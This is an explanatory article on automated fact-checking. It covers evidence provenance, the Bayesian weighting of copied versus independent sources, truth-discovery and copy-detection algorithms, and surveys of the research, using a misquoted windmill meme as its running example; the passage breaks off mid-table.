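# Automated fact-checking systems and why evidence provenance matters for user trust

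## What automated fact-checking is and what evidence provenance means

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement holds up against evidence. A system takes a claim, searches for relevant documents, gives a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted", and usually adds a justification, a short text that explains the verdict. Journalists do the same job by hand at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, where one claim can take hours or days. Evidence provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence comes from: who published it, when, which passage it appears in, and what sources it drew on. Commercial search products increasingly show part of that record, typically as links beside the answer. The links may help people judge the answer or may just make it look trustworthy, and much of the research on these systems bears on which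 happens.

### From the newsroom to the chatbot

The idea of automated fact-checking grew out of computational journalism, an effort to give reporters tools from database research and language processing. In *Fact Checking*, Vlachos and Riedel (2014) turned it into a task that computer scientists could work on. They defined fact-checking as assigning a truth value to a claim in a particular context, and they split the journalist's routine into four steps: extract the statements to check, construct questions about them, get answers from relevant sources, and reach a verdict.

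Vlachos and Riedel also built a small dataset from PolitiFact and the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4. They kept 106 of the 221 statements they examined, dropping predictions, claims about causes, and verdicts that rested on material nobody could find online. They also left out the journalists' written analyses, partly because the wording gave the verdict away. They believed that users would trust a verdict only if it came with such an analysis, but their proposed evaluation did not cover the analyses.

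Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the work a little differently, into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Researchers long built separate models for most of these stages. A language model with web search now does the whole job in one product. The user pastes in a claim, and the model writes the queries, reads the pages and returns an answer with reasons and links. The user sees only this result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it.

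### One claim through the pipeline

Since at least 2015, a meme has circulated with the claim that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without ever producing the energy that went into building it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran this claim and seven others through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, to make materials for an experiment with human readers. They published the materials, so anyone can follow the claim from stage to stage.

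The first step is claim detection, which usually selects claims for check-worthiness, meaning that the public would want to know whether they are true. Some researchers instead select claims that can be checked, which excludes "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody can collect the evidence. The windmill claim meets both criteria. Facebook's programme against false news flagged the meme in 2019, and Greenberg (2021), in *Actually, wind turbines easily produce more power than it takes to build*, found it on Facebook again two years later. Software can detect repeated claims like this by matching new posts against old fact-checks, but this does not work for a claim that no one has checked before.

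Detection also requires identifying which claim to check. The meme contains two, which need different evidence. One is that Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian professor, wrote the words, and the other is that wind turbines never generate as much energy as it takes to build them. Putterman (2019), in *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy*, rated the attribution for PolitiFact. Climate Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy*, a review by scientists, rated the statement about energy.

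At the retrieval stage, the model in the experiment received two extracts with the publishers' names removed. One matches Putterman's article and explains that the meme leaves out most of a quotation, including the point that a well-placed turbine could repay its energy within three years. The other matches a single line from Climate Feedback, which gives the verdict "Factually Inaccurate" and restates it in one sentence. Both pieces of evidence were therefore other people's fact-checks, and the second lacked the payback figures that the scientists had supplied further down the page.

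The model's verdict was "False", with a certainty of 31 per cent. Its justification, which cited the misquotation and the three-year figure, was sound. But a separate explanation of the certainty score treated the words "never generate" in PolitiFact's headline as agreement with the claim, and so as a reason to doubt the verdict, although PolitiFact quoted those words to deny them.

Neither extract contained the origin of the sentence. Snopes, another fact-checking site, traced the meme to an August 2015 post in a Google+ group that calls climate change a hoax. The words come from a chapter by the earth scientist David Hughes in *Carbon Shift* (2009), which Homer-Dixon co-edited. In *No . . . I did not say wind energy is ‘Idiot Power’*, Homer-Dixon printed the passage with the missing words restored in brackets. Hughes asks how long a windmill must run before it repays the energy spent on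 it. He answers that three years or less could be enough at a good site, but "in a poor location, energy payback may be never". The sentence in the meme comes next and opens with "That is". Whoever made the meme cut the question, the answer and the "That is", which turned a remark about badly placed windmills into one about all windmills.

Tracing the quotation establishes what Hughes meant and removes the meme's only authority, but it doesn't show whether a turbine generates more energy than it requires. For that, Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019) cites separate research. In a 2014 study, two-megawatt turbines in the north-western United States generated as much energy as they required within five to six months. In a 2010 analysis of fifty studies, the average turbine produced twenty times the energy it required. Greenberg found one study in which turbines took much longer to break even on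 energy, about six years, but this is still well short of the twenty years for which manufacturers design many turbines.

Putterman's article names Hughes and quotes his passage in full. The extract given to the model has an ellipsis in place of those paragraphs. A reader of the extract could tell that someone had cut a quotation, but not whose it was or where to find it.

### What a verdict label means

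The simplest systems choose between "true" and "false". Many add a third label for claims that the available evidence cannot decide, and others copy journalists' graded scales. These scales exist because claims are often partly right. Vlachos and Riedel give the example of a British chancellor who said that real household disposable income was rising. Whether it had risen depended on which quarters one compared, and Channel 4 rated the claim half true. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, mention an even finer label, "correct but misleading without extra context". It would suit the windmill sentence quite well. Read literally, the sentence says only that *a* windmill *could* fail to repay its energy, and one in a bad enough spot could. Full Fact rated the sentence "Incorrect" but acknowledged the exception for poor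 locations in the same verdict.

Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for systems that work from evidence, because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. Unlike "false", "refuted" describes how the claim about wind turbines relates to particular documents, so the label can change even when the facts about the turbines do not. If a system retrieves only the meme and a few posts that repeat it, the right label is "supported", but it becomes "refuted" once the system also has Hughes's full passage and the payback studies. "Not enough evidence" also depends on what the system retrieved, since it may mean only that the search was poor.

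Before a "supported" claim can be called true, someone has to establish that the documents are reliable and that nothing important is missing from them. This is why provenance matters and why a list of retrieved documents is a thin justification. Guo and colleagues call such a list a rather weak baseline because it leaves out how the system used the evidence and what it assumed. They also separate a justification's plausibility (how convincing it is) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the verdict), since a justification can be convincing without being faithful.

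### Four ways of showing where evidence comes from

*PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something that can be used to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Fact-checking systems vary widely in how much of this information they show.

Some systems show a publisher's name, which helps the reader see who is speaking and what interest they may have. For example, one claim in the materials of Warren and colleagues is that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Both extracts for this claim come from tea sellers advertising their own plastic-free bags, and the companies' names happen to appear in the text. A reader who notices this will be more careful with what the sellers write about other companies' tea bags. But anyone who writes a text can easily attach a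 name to it, as Homer-Dixon found out. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes claimed provenance, which is whatever a text asserts about its own origin, from authenticated provenance, which someone has established by means outside the text.

A link lets the reader check the source, but on its own it shows only that a citation exists. The linked page can be relevant and still contradict the claim. Wang and colleagues list five conditions that current systems often fail to distinguish: the presence of a citation, the relevance of the source, support for the claim, contradiction of the claim, and the omission of evidence.

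Showing the supporting passage saves readers from having to look it up and makes it easier to judge whether it supports the claim. It also allows some automatic checking. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method in which a language model copies out a quotation for each claim and ordinary text matching then locates it in the source document. This catches invented quotations, but the paper notes that a real quotation may still not support the claim. The windmill meme, for example, would pass a matching program because its sentences appear word for word in Hughes's chapter. It is misleading because it omits the lines just before the last one, so a passage's usefulness depends on how much of the surrounding text is shown with it.

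The fullest record is the chain back to the primary source, which is the original document, dataset or witness. Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, represent this chain for claims as a provenance graph. Each node is a source together with the statement it made, and each arrow runs from an earlier statement to a later one that it influenced. The arrow's label shows whether the later statement is identical to the earlier one, paraphrases it, follows from it, or was merely prompted by it. Their program has to infer all this from what it finds on the web, so the graph can be wrong. For the windmill claim, the graph would run from Hughes's chapter to the 2015 meme and on to the later Facebook posts. Going by the words, the first arrow should be labelled "identical", but the meme drops the condition attached to those words, and no label in the scheme covers that.

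The same kind of chain can start from a piece of evidence, such as PolitiFact's article, and lead back to what that article relied on. Where it should end depends on the question. Hughes's chapter is the primary source for what Hughes wrote. If the question is how quickly turbines generate as much energy as they took to build, the chain has to reach the measurements behind the energy payback studies.

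### Media provenance is something else

"Provenance" also has a narrower technical meaning, the history of a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard that lets cameras and editing programs attach a signed record to an image, video, audio file or document. The record can include when and where the file originated, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the file, which makes later tampering detectable. C2PA warns in its explainer that this information alone cannot show whether the content is true. With such a record, the windmill meme might come with proof of which program produced the image and that nobody had altered it since, but the record would not supply the sentences missing from Hughes's quote.

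### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is behaviour, whether the person follows the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how studies measure the two and warn against inferring one from the other. People may follow a system they distrust because they have no alternative or, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, to save time and reduce their workload. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

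Suppose a user checks twenty claims with a system that gets ten right and ten wrong. The user follows nine of the ten correct answers and eight of the ten wrong ones, so underreliance is 10 per cent and overreliance is 80 per cent. Researchers who counted only agreement would record 17 out of 20 and might report that the tool is well trusted. But the user made the right choice only 11 times, nine times by following the system and twice by rejecting its answer, which is barely better than chance. If the system then shows its sources, and the user still follows nine correct answers but only three wrong ones, reliance falls from 17 to 12 while right choices rise from 11 to 16. If seeing the sources had instead led the user to follow every answer, reliance would have risen to 20 and right choices would have fallen to 10.

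Calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and counting how often people follow it. These counts can be misleading, since people sometimes agree with a system because they already knew the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore looks only at cases where the user's first judgement differed from the system's, and measures overreliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that the user switches to.

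Certainty scores can help users calibrate their trust, but they would have misled users about two of the claims in Warren and colleagues' materials. The model was only 31 per cent certain about the windmill claim, which it got right, and 73 per cent certain that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, which was wrong. A user who opened the first tea bag extract would have found the words "not all tea bags" in it. Warren and colleagues chose their eight claims to include such cases, so these two don't show how often scores mislead.

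## Why the origin of evidence changes its weight

Two reports with the same wording can deserve different amounts of belief, depending on who made them and where those people got their information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Computer scientists have built on it to estimate how reliable websites are and to detect copying among them. Philosophers have asked more broadly what entitles anyone to believe what others tell them.

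### One report and five reports

Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds, and then a source affirms it. The reader knows from experience that this source affirms true claims with probability 0.8 and false claims with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 4. The odds rise from even to 4 to 1, so the reader's probability for the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

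Everything the reader knows about a source affects the weight of its report through one ratio, the share of true claims the source affirms divided by the share of false claims it affirms. A source that affirms 80 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones has a ratio of 1, so its report should not change the reader's belief. If a source affirms a larger share of false claims than of true ones, its support counts against the claim. The reader's conclusion also depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand. A claim that seemed to have a 1 per cent chance of being true rises only to about 4 per cent after a report with a ratio of 4.

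Suppose five such sources affirm the claim. If they are independent, meaning that each would be right or wrong regardless of what the others reported, the reader multiplies the odds by 4 five times. The odds become 1,024 to 1, and belief rises to about 0.999. But if four of the sources copied the first, they would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong. The chance of seeing all five reports is still 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so belief stays at 0.8.

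Readers often cannot tell whether reports are independent or copied, and even a slight suspicion of copying makes the evidence much weaker. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the five reports are copies of one, belief falls from 0.999 to 0.95, and the odds fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 18 to 1. With a 50 per cent chance, belief is 0.85. The odds fall this far because five independent sources would all affirm a false claim only about three times in 10,000, whereas one source and its four copiers would do so one time in five. A provenance record that rules out copying can therefore strengthen belief more than several further reports of unknown origin.

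*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) uses a more general version of this model. A source gives the true value with probability A and divides the remaining probability evenly among n false values. In the example above, A is 0.8 and n is 1, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, because sources that err independently are less likely to pick the same one. Two independent sources that agree raise belief in their answer to 0.94 on a yes-or-no question, and to 0.994 on a question with eleven equally likely answers.

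### Learning which sources to trust

Unlike the reader in the example, a program that collects facts from thousands of websites usually doesn't know each source's record, and it has no list of true answers to check the facts against. Truth-discovery algorithms try to estimate the sources' reliability and the true answers together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that these algorithms all give more weight to sources that often provide true information, and count information as true when heavily weighted sources support it. A typical algorithm starts by giving every source the same weight, works out the most likely truths, uses them to revise the weights, and repeats the last two steps until the answers settle.

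TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu presented in 2007, is one of the best-known truth-discovery algorithms. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, uses an example to show what a single round of it does. Five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. Only database A is right about all of them. D and E copied from C, and E made a mistake in copying.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
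|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
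| Trust at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trust after one round | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The simplest form of TruthFinder defines confidence in a value as the probability that at least one of the sources giving it is right. Three databases put Carey at BEA, so if every source has a trust score of 0.8, the confidence in BEA is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.992. Only A lists UC Irvine, which gets 0.8. The two figures add up to more than 1 because the formula ignores the sources that disagree. Each database's new trust score is the average confidence in its five values. For A, those are 0.992, 0.96, 0.9997, 0.8 and 0.96, which average 0.94. C and D get 0.99, although they are wrong about three of the five people. In the next round, these higher scores raise the confidence in BEA above 0.99999, while UC Irvine gets only 0.94.

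TruthFinder uses a dampening factor of 0.3, which reduces the weight of every source to allow for possible copying. With this factor, the scores after one round are about 0.76 for A and 0.83 for C, so the copied database still scores higher. When Dong and colleagues worked through the example, TruthFinder accepted every value in C. A uniform discount cannot fix the problem, because it penalises A for copying that only D and E did.

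Knowledge-Based Trust, a Google project, applied the same kind of reasoning to the web. It estimated how accurate a page was from the facts on it, whereas search engines had long judged pages by signals such as links, which mostly capture popularity. It used 2.8 billion statements of the form "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", which 16 extraction programs had pulled from more than two billion pages.

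Extraction programs often misread pages, and a simple algorithm would treat their mistakes as errors in the pages. In an example from the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Five extraction programs read the eight pages, and their output contains "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. The Google model therefore estimates separately whether a page really contains a statement and whether the statement is true. Three of the programs mostly agree with one another, so the model can attribute most of the mistaken "Kenya" readings to the other two. A fact-checking system that reads its evidence with a language model needs to make the same distinction, because a bad summary of a good source looks the same as an accurate summary of a bad one.

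Dong and colleagues obtained trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, and the scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 fell in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. This is good evidence that a site's popularity is a poor guide to its accuracy. But the researchers judged each site on ten short facts of the kind a program can extract, so a site could get facts such as birthplaces right and still quote a source misleadingly.

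Some of these websites copy facts from other websites. The project did not correct for that because nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources.

### Telling copying from agreement

Copy detection had existed on a smaller scale since 2009, when Dong and colleagues published the paper with the five databases. The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two good sources will agree on many right answers without copying each other, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

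The paper turns this into a formula for the probability that two sources are dependent. One of its tests assumes that sources err 20 per cent of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that copiers copy 80 per cent of what they publish. Under these assumptions, each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each wrong answer they share multiplies the odds by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

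The formula depends on which answers are errors, so the algorithm alternates between estimating copying and estimating truth. In the example of the five databases, it first gives A and B a 0.87 probability of being dependent because they agree about three people. Once the first round has identified those answers as correct, the probability drops to 0.18. The probability stays high for C, D and E because they share errors. Discounting the copies gets four of the five employers right, and a version that also estimates each database's accuracy gets all five.

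The algorithm reduces a suspected copier's vote instead of discarding it, because copiers sometimes add or check information themselves. For example, three sources might agree, where each pair has a 40 per cent chance of being dependent and copiers copy 80 per cent of the time. The first source would count as one vote, the second as 0.68 and the third as 0.46, for a total of about two votes instead of three.

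Dong and colleagues compared ways of combining conflicting sources, using data from 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Majority voting gave the right authors for 71 per cent of the books. Accounting for the shops' accuracy raised this to 79 per cent, accounting for copying between shops raised it to 83 per cent, and doing both raised it to 87 per cent. A vote among the ten most copied shops was right for only 58 per cent. In a simulation where 80 per cent of the sources were copiers, algorithms that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote. A system that scores its sources' reliability without considering where they got their information can therefore be less accurate than one that just counts how many sources agree.

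Shared errors can reveal that sources copied from one another, but Li and colleagues point out that they are a poor guide when the original source is good. If fifty newspapers print the reports of a news agency that is nearly always right, they will share few errors that could reveal the copying. When the agency does make a mistake, fifty newspapers will appear to confirm it. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention two false reports that spread across many sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. The United story was a 2002 article about the airline's first bankruptcy that resurfaced in 2008 without its original date. Seeing that date would have let readers recognize the story as old without any statistical analysis.

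The method is also much weaker when there are few ways to be wrong. With two possible wrong answers instead of 100, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by only about 8. Most claims fact-checkers handle are either supported or refuted, so verdicts alone give little information about who copied whom, and details give more. Two websites that both call the windmill claim true may have reached that view separately, but if both print the quotation with the same lines missing, their copies almost certainly have a common origin.

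### Can a majority certify itself?

Truth discovery looks circular because the algorithm uses the credibility of claims to rate their sources, then uses those ratings to judge the claims. If most sources coordinate on a falsehood, each makes the others look reliable, as C, D and E did in the table.

The survey by Li and colleagues illustrates the strengths of truth discovery with an example that also shows how serious this problem is. Three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 lists Obama as born in Hawaii, and the other two list Kenya. Majority voting picks Kenya, whereas truth discovery is supposed to pick Hawaii because Source 2 is more reliable overall. But nothing in the lists makes Source 2 look more reliable than Source 3. The two agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and all three sources differ about Gandhi. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about Washington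 and with Source 3 about Obama. An algorithm that starts with equal weights and has only these lists has no grounds for preferring Source 2 on both Washington and Obama, so someone has to supply outside knowledge to get Hawaii.

Dong and colleagues avoid the circularity by assuming that an independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. With 100 possible wrong answers, this condition is easy to meet. Sources could be wrong 98 per cent of the time and the most common answer would still be the best guess, as long as their errors were scattered. For a yes-or-no claim, however, sources must be right more than half the time. This is often doubtful for the claims that fact-checkers select, many of which became worth checking because large numbers of people had repeated them.

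Dong and colleagues also tested how well copy detection withstands deliberate deception. They started with 25 honest sources, only five of them independent, and added a group of falsifiers who all gave the same false value for a chosen item. One falsifier led and the rest copied. When the followers copied everything, even 1,000 of them could not overturn a single true value. When they copied only half the time and otherwise answered at random, they looked independent, and six were enough. Four were enough if the leader was right about everything else and the followers copied 80 per cent of the time, but falsifying five values this way would have taken more than 700. Copy detection is therefore much weaker against a few otherwise accurate sources that agree on one lie than against crude repetition.

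A more general reply to the circularity objection is to start from independently established facts. According to Li and colleagues, even a small set of known truths improves the results. Such facts also address the problem of equal starting weights, which favour the majority. In one task they cite, 62 per cent of the correct answers each came from only one or two of 18 systems, so a majority vote would have missed most of the correct answers. When the Google team used Freebase, a public database of facts, to help set its starting estimates, the average squared error in its judgements of truth fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The true gain may be smaller, since Freebase also supplied much of the answer key. And using Freebase answers the circularity objection only for someone who already has reason to trust it.

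### Judging sources by the evidence they offer

Some sources state the claim being checked, but many only publish an article from which readers draw their own conclusions. In *Evidence-based Trustworthiness*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2019) built a model called JELTA that covers both cases. One of their examples is the rumour that the American newsreader Tom Brokaw wanted a colleague, Brian Williams, fired. One website asserted it outright. Others ran related stories, and a program had to work out whether a sentence in them supported the rumour.

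JELTA gives each source an honesty score, the probability that a claim it asserts is true. It also estimates how often the source offers true evidence and how often it offers false evidence. If those rates are 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, and true and false claims are equally common, then 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, of the source's evidence is true. The model keeps this figure close to the honesty score because it assumes that sources that make true claims also tend to offer true evidence. The program that links sentences to claims makes mistakes, so JELTA also estimates how reliable each link is, partly from the overlap in wording and names.

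Zhang and colleagues report that their model, JELTA, clearly improves on earlier methods on 201 real rumours and on an artificial dataset. The artificial data is weak support for the model because the researchers randomly chose which claims would count as true and gave each source evidence about as good as its claims, which is the pattern JELTA assumes. JELTA also treats sources as independent. It could learn that an outlet's articles tend to support true claims, but it would count ten outlets that reprinted the same article as ten pieces of evidence.

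The provenance graph that the same researchers proposed in 2020 addresses this gap. Their main example is the claim that Facebook will soon charge its users. A search turns up several websites that discuss the fee, and a simple system would count them. The graph leads back through them to *National Report*, a fake news site, which had written that Facebook could cease to exist unless it dealt with its rising costs. Under Bayes' rule, the number of reports matters less than the number of separate original sources, and most of these reports share one.

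Some arrows in such a graph mean only that one statement prompted another, which is no reason to discount the later one. Zhang and colleagues count even statements that contradict the original as prompted by it. A journalist who hears the rumour about fees, calls Facebook and reports the answer took the topic from the rumour, but not the evidence, so it would be a mistake to discount the report as a copy. However, the method would treat copiers who hide their source as independent, because it looks only for sources that an article mentions. Zhang and colleagues say they have not solved this problem and leave uncited influences to future work.

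### Where a chain of sources stops

Tracing a claim back also matters when there is only one line of transmission, because every retelling can introduce errors. In the first example, the source's report raises belief to 0.8. If each person who passes it on accidentally reverses it one time in ten, the report raises belief only to 0.74 after one retelling and to 0.65 after three. A reader who can go back to the original recovers the full 0.8, but no more, because the original may itself be wrong.

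In *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, Vitali and Pasqual (2026) argue that a statement of the form "according to X, the claim is true" raises two separate questions, whether X said it and whether it is true. All four combinations of answers occur. Archbishop Ussher did date the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, so the attribution is correct even though the claim is false. "According to Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica*" contains a true claim with an impossible attribution, because Vasari died in 1574. The common standards for recording provenance leave the truth of the claim open. Vitali and Pasqual object that this also erases the difference between "X proved it" and "X supposed it", which readers need to decide how much weight to give the attribution.

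If tracing a claim never proves it, the reader has to stop somewhere. *A Framework to Support the Trust Process in News and Social Media* (Laufer and Schwabe, 2018) describes a person who does not trust the source of a claim and asks for supporting evidence. That evidence consists of further claims with their own sources, and the person keeps questioning until they reach a source they accept. In many societies, certain offices are accepted as such sources by convention. For example, Obama's birth certificate legally settled where he was born.

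Schwabe (2021), in *Information Disorders, Moral Values and the Dispute of Narratives*, calls these stopping points anchors and argues that they depend on what the person is about to do. Asking someone's age is enough for recommending a film to them, but a shop that sells alcohol needs to see an identity document. Sometimes the chain ends because there is nothing more to find. People then often rely on whether several independent sources agree, which brings back the problem of copying.

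Schwabe also holds that anchors ultimately rest on moral values. If so, two people could follow the same links to the same document and still disagree about whether it settles the matter. The claim about moral values is stronger than the argument needs, and the paper supports it mainly by citing other researchers' work on moral framing and motivated reasoning. It is hard to dispute the weaker point that a provenance record shows where a claim comes from, but readers have to supply the anchor themselves.

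### Testimony, trust and checking

Philosophers discuss these questions as problems of testimony, which is their term for what people believe because someone told them. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we are entitled to believe others only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that we are naturally disposed to believe what we hear, and that this disposition needs no support from experience. The Bayesian reader follows Hume, since the figures 0.8 and 0.2 summarize past experience. But few people have checked the record of an encyclopaedia or a health agency, and checking it would require relying on other people's reports.

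The trust at stake here is *epistemic trust*. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) uses the term for situations in which we have to believe others in order to learn about the world, and notes that they involve a gap in knowledge between the person who asks and the source. This gap makes sources useful but also hard to assess, because someone who knew enough to judge each statement on its merits would have little need to ask.

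In the influential paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trusting someone as leaving something one cares about in their hands, accepting that they could harm it but expecting that they will not. The trusted person has some discretion over how to look after it, so constant supervision would defeat the purpose. Others have concluded that trusting someone means, at least partly, monitoring them less. Ferrario and Loi apply this idea to artificial intelligence in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), calling it "trust as anti-monitoring". Similarly, Laufer and Schwabe write that an agent who trusts a piece of information relies on it "without further analysis".

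Bayes' rule gives the value of a report for someone who knows the source's record and keeps track of copying. Only experiments can show whether readers do either of these things, or whether language models give less weight to evidence that reaches them in several copies.

Theory shows why the effect of displaying sources is hard to predict. Suppose checking a citation takes a reader one minute, and acting on a false answer would waste ten. If a check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above one in ten. A reader who is 80 per cent sure of the answer should therefore check, but one who is 95 per cent sure should not. If merely seeing links raises a reader's confidence from 80 to 95 per cent, the reader no longer has a reason to check, even though the links have made checking possible.

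Trusting citations without checking them can be reasonable. An author who knows that anyone could follow the links has a reason to cite honestly, and the few readers who do follow them may protect everyone else. But this works only if enough people check and can share what they find, and a chatbot's answer may have just one reader. Provenance is most useful to people who check it, which people who trust the answer are least likely to do.

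## What the literature surveys cover and assume

The reliability of a source should matter as much as what it reports, but most automated fact-checking systems assume their sources are reliable. Researchers who survey the literature have pointed this out since 2018. Their surveys also show how ideas about what makes a good justification have changed.

### What each survey added

Thorne and Vlachos (2018), in *Automated Fact Checking*, found research communities that were often unaware of one another. Deciding whether an article supports its own headline, for example, had three names. Thorne and Vlachos compared systems by their inputs, outputs and, above all, evidence. Some systems used no evidence and judged a claim by its wording, so a false statement in a sober tone could pass. Others used the speaker's record, databases, news articles, older fact-checks or the way a rumour spread on social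 media. In FEVER, a task with 185,000 short claims to check against Wikipedia, systems had to identify the sentences that justified a "supported" or "refuted" verdict, and a correct verdict with the wrong sentences was marked wrong.

Two later surveys were narrower. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, compared how systems explain their verdicts. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, asked which parts of professional fact-checkers' work software could support. They found a "partial disconnection" between what fact-checkers wanted and what researchers were building. Guo and colleagues then brought the whole process into one framework, adding claim detection and justification production, which the 2018 survey had left out.

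Eldifrawi and colleagues (2024) also surveyed justifications, classifying systems partly by whether they produce the verdict or the justification first. By then many researchers were using large language models. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 articles on fact-checking with these models, selected from 14,685 search results. It covers accuracy measures, invented statements, datasets, training and prompting, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives retrieved documents before it writes its answer. It also includes a comparison with four other reviews, one of which, by Dmonte and colleagues (2024), covers whole systems from retrieval to explanation.

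Some reviews from 2026 are more specialised. *SoK* (2026) covers formal methods, which use mathematical logic to prove that a conclusion or a program is correct. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) classifies the risks of fact-checking systems and considers how those risks spread.

### When the trusted source is wrong

Guo and colleagues point out that most systems implicitly assume access to a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. Evidence then means whatever the system can retrieve from that source, and a claim counts as true if it agrees with the evidence. Eldifrawi and colleagues make the same assumption when they describe retrieval as collecting data "from trustworthy sources", and their description includes no step for identifying them.

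One of their examples can show what happens when the source is wrong. The claim is that the director of the film *Interstellar* was born in 1960. One retrieved passage names Christopher Nolan as the director and another gives his date of birth as 30 July 1970, so the verdict is "refuted". If someone changed 1970 to 1960 on the trusted page, the system would retrieve the same passages, reason just as well and return "supported". Its link would work, the linked passage would support the claim, and the justification would accurately describe the reasoning. Better retrieval would not fix the verdict, because it would only find the wrong date more reliably. A benchmark could also miss the error, since an answer key drawn from the same page would mark "supported" as correct.

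The assumption is reasonable because a fixed source makes systems easier to build and compare. But Thorne and Vlachos warned that a system for the open web must also handle evidence that may be false. They borrowed a distinction from journalism between verification, which often means establishing the source, date and location of material, and fact-checking, which examines the claim's logic and context. On this view, verification must come first, but automated systems rarely included it. Guo and colleagues say that for real use, journalists or software must select the evidence. Full Fact, for example, uses tables and legal documents from government bodies.

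Search results are a weaker substitute for a trusted source than an encyclopaedia is. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) notes that search engines rank pages by relevance, and that a page repeating a false claim word for word is highly relevant to it.

Assuming that certain sources are trustworthy also doesn't help when two of them disagree. Guo and colleagues suggest comparing sources with one another or with known facts, as truth-discovery algorithms do, but comparing sources is unreliable if some have copied others. Thorne and Vlachos point out that even the most reputable sources contain mistakes, so giving each source a single trust score doesn't solve the problem either.

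*The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) argues that even credible evidence can mislead. Users may accept a document as the best evidence because the system ranked it first. If the system shows many documents without their provenance, users may be swayed by the number, even if all the documents come from one source. Prejudiced readers can also draw false conclusions from accurate evidence. The paper bases these arguments on earlier research into search engines, AI advice and prejudice, and does not test them on users of fact-checking systems. Showing provenance would directly address only the problem of documents that share a source.

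### Eight criteria for a good explanation

Kotonya and Toni compared ten systems against eight criteria. They took seven from a general list for machine learning by Sokol and Flach (2019) and added impartiality, which they drew from writing on journalism.

| Criterion | Meaning | Systems that considered it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
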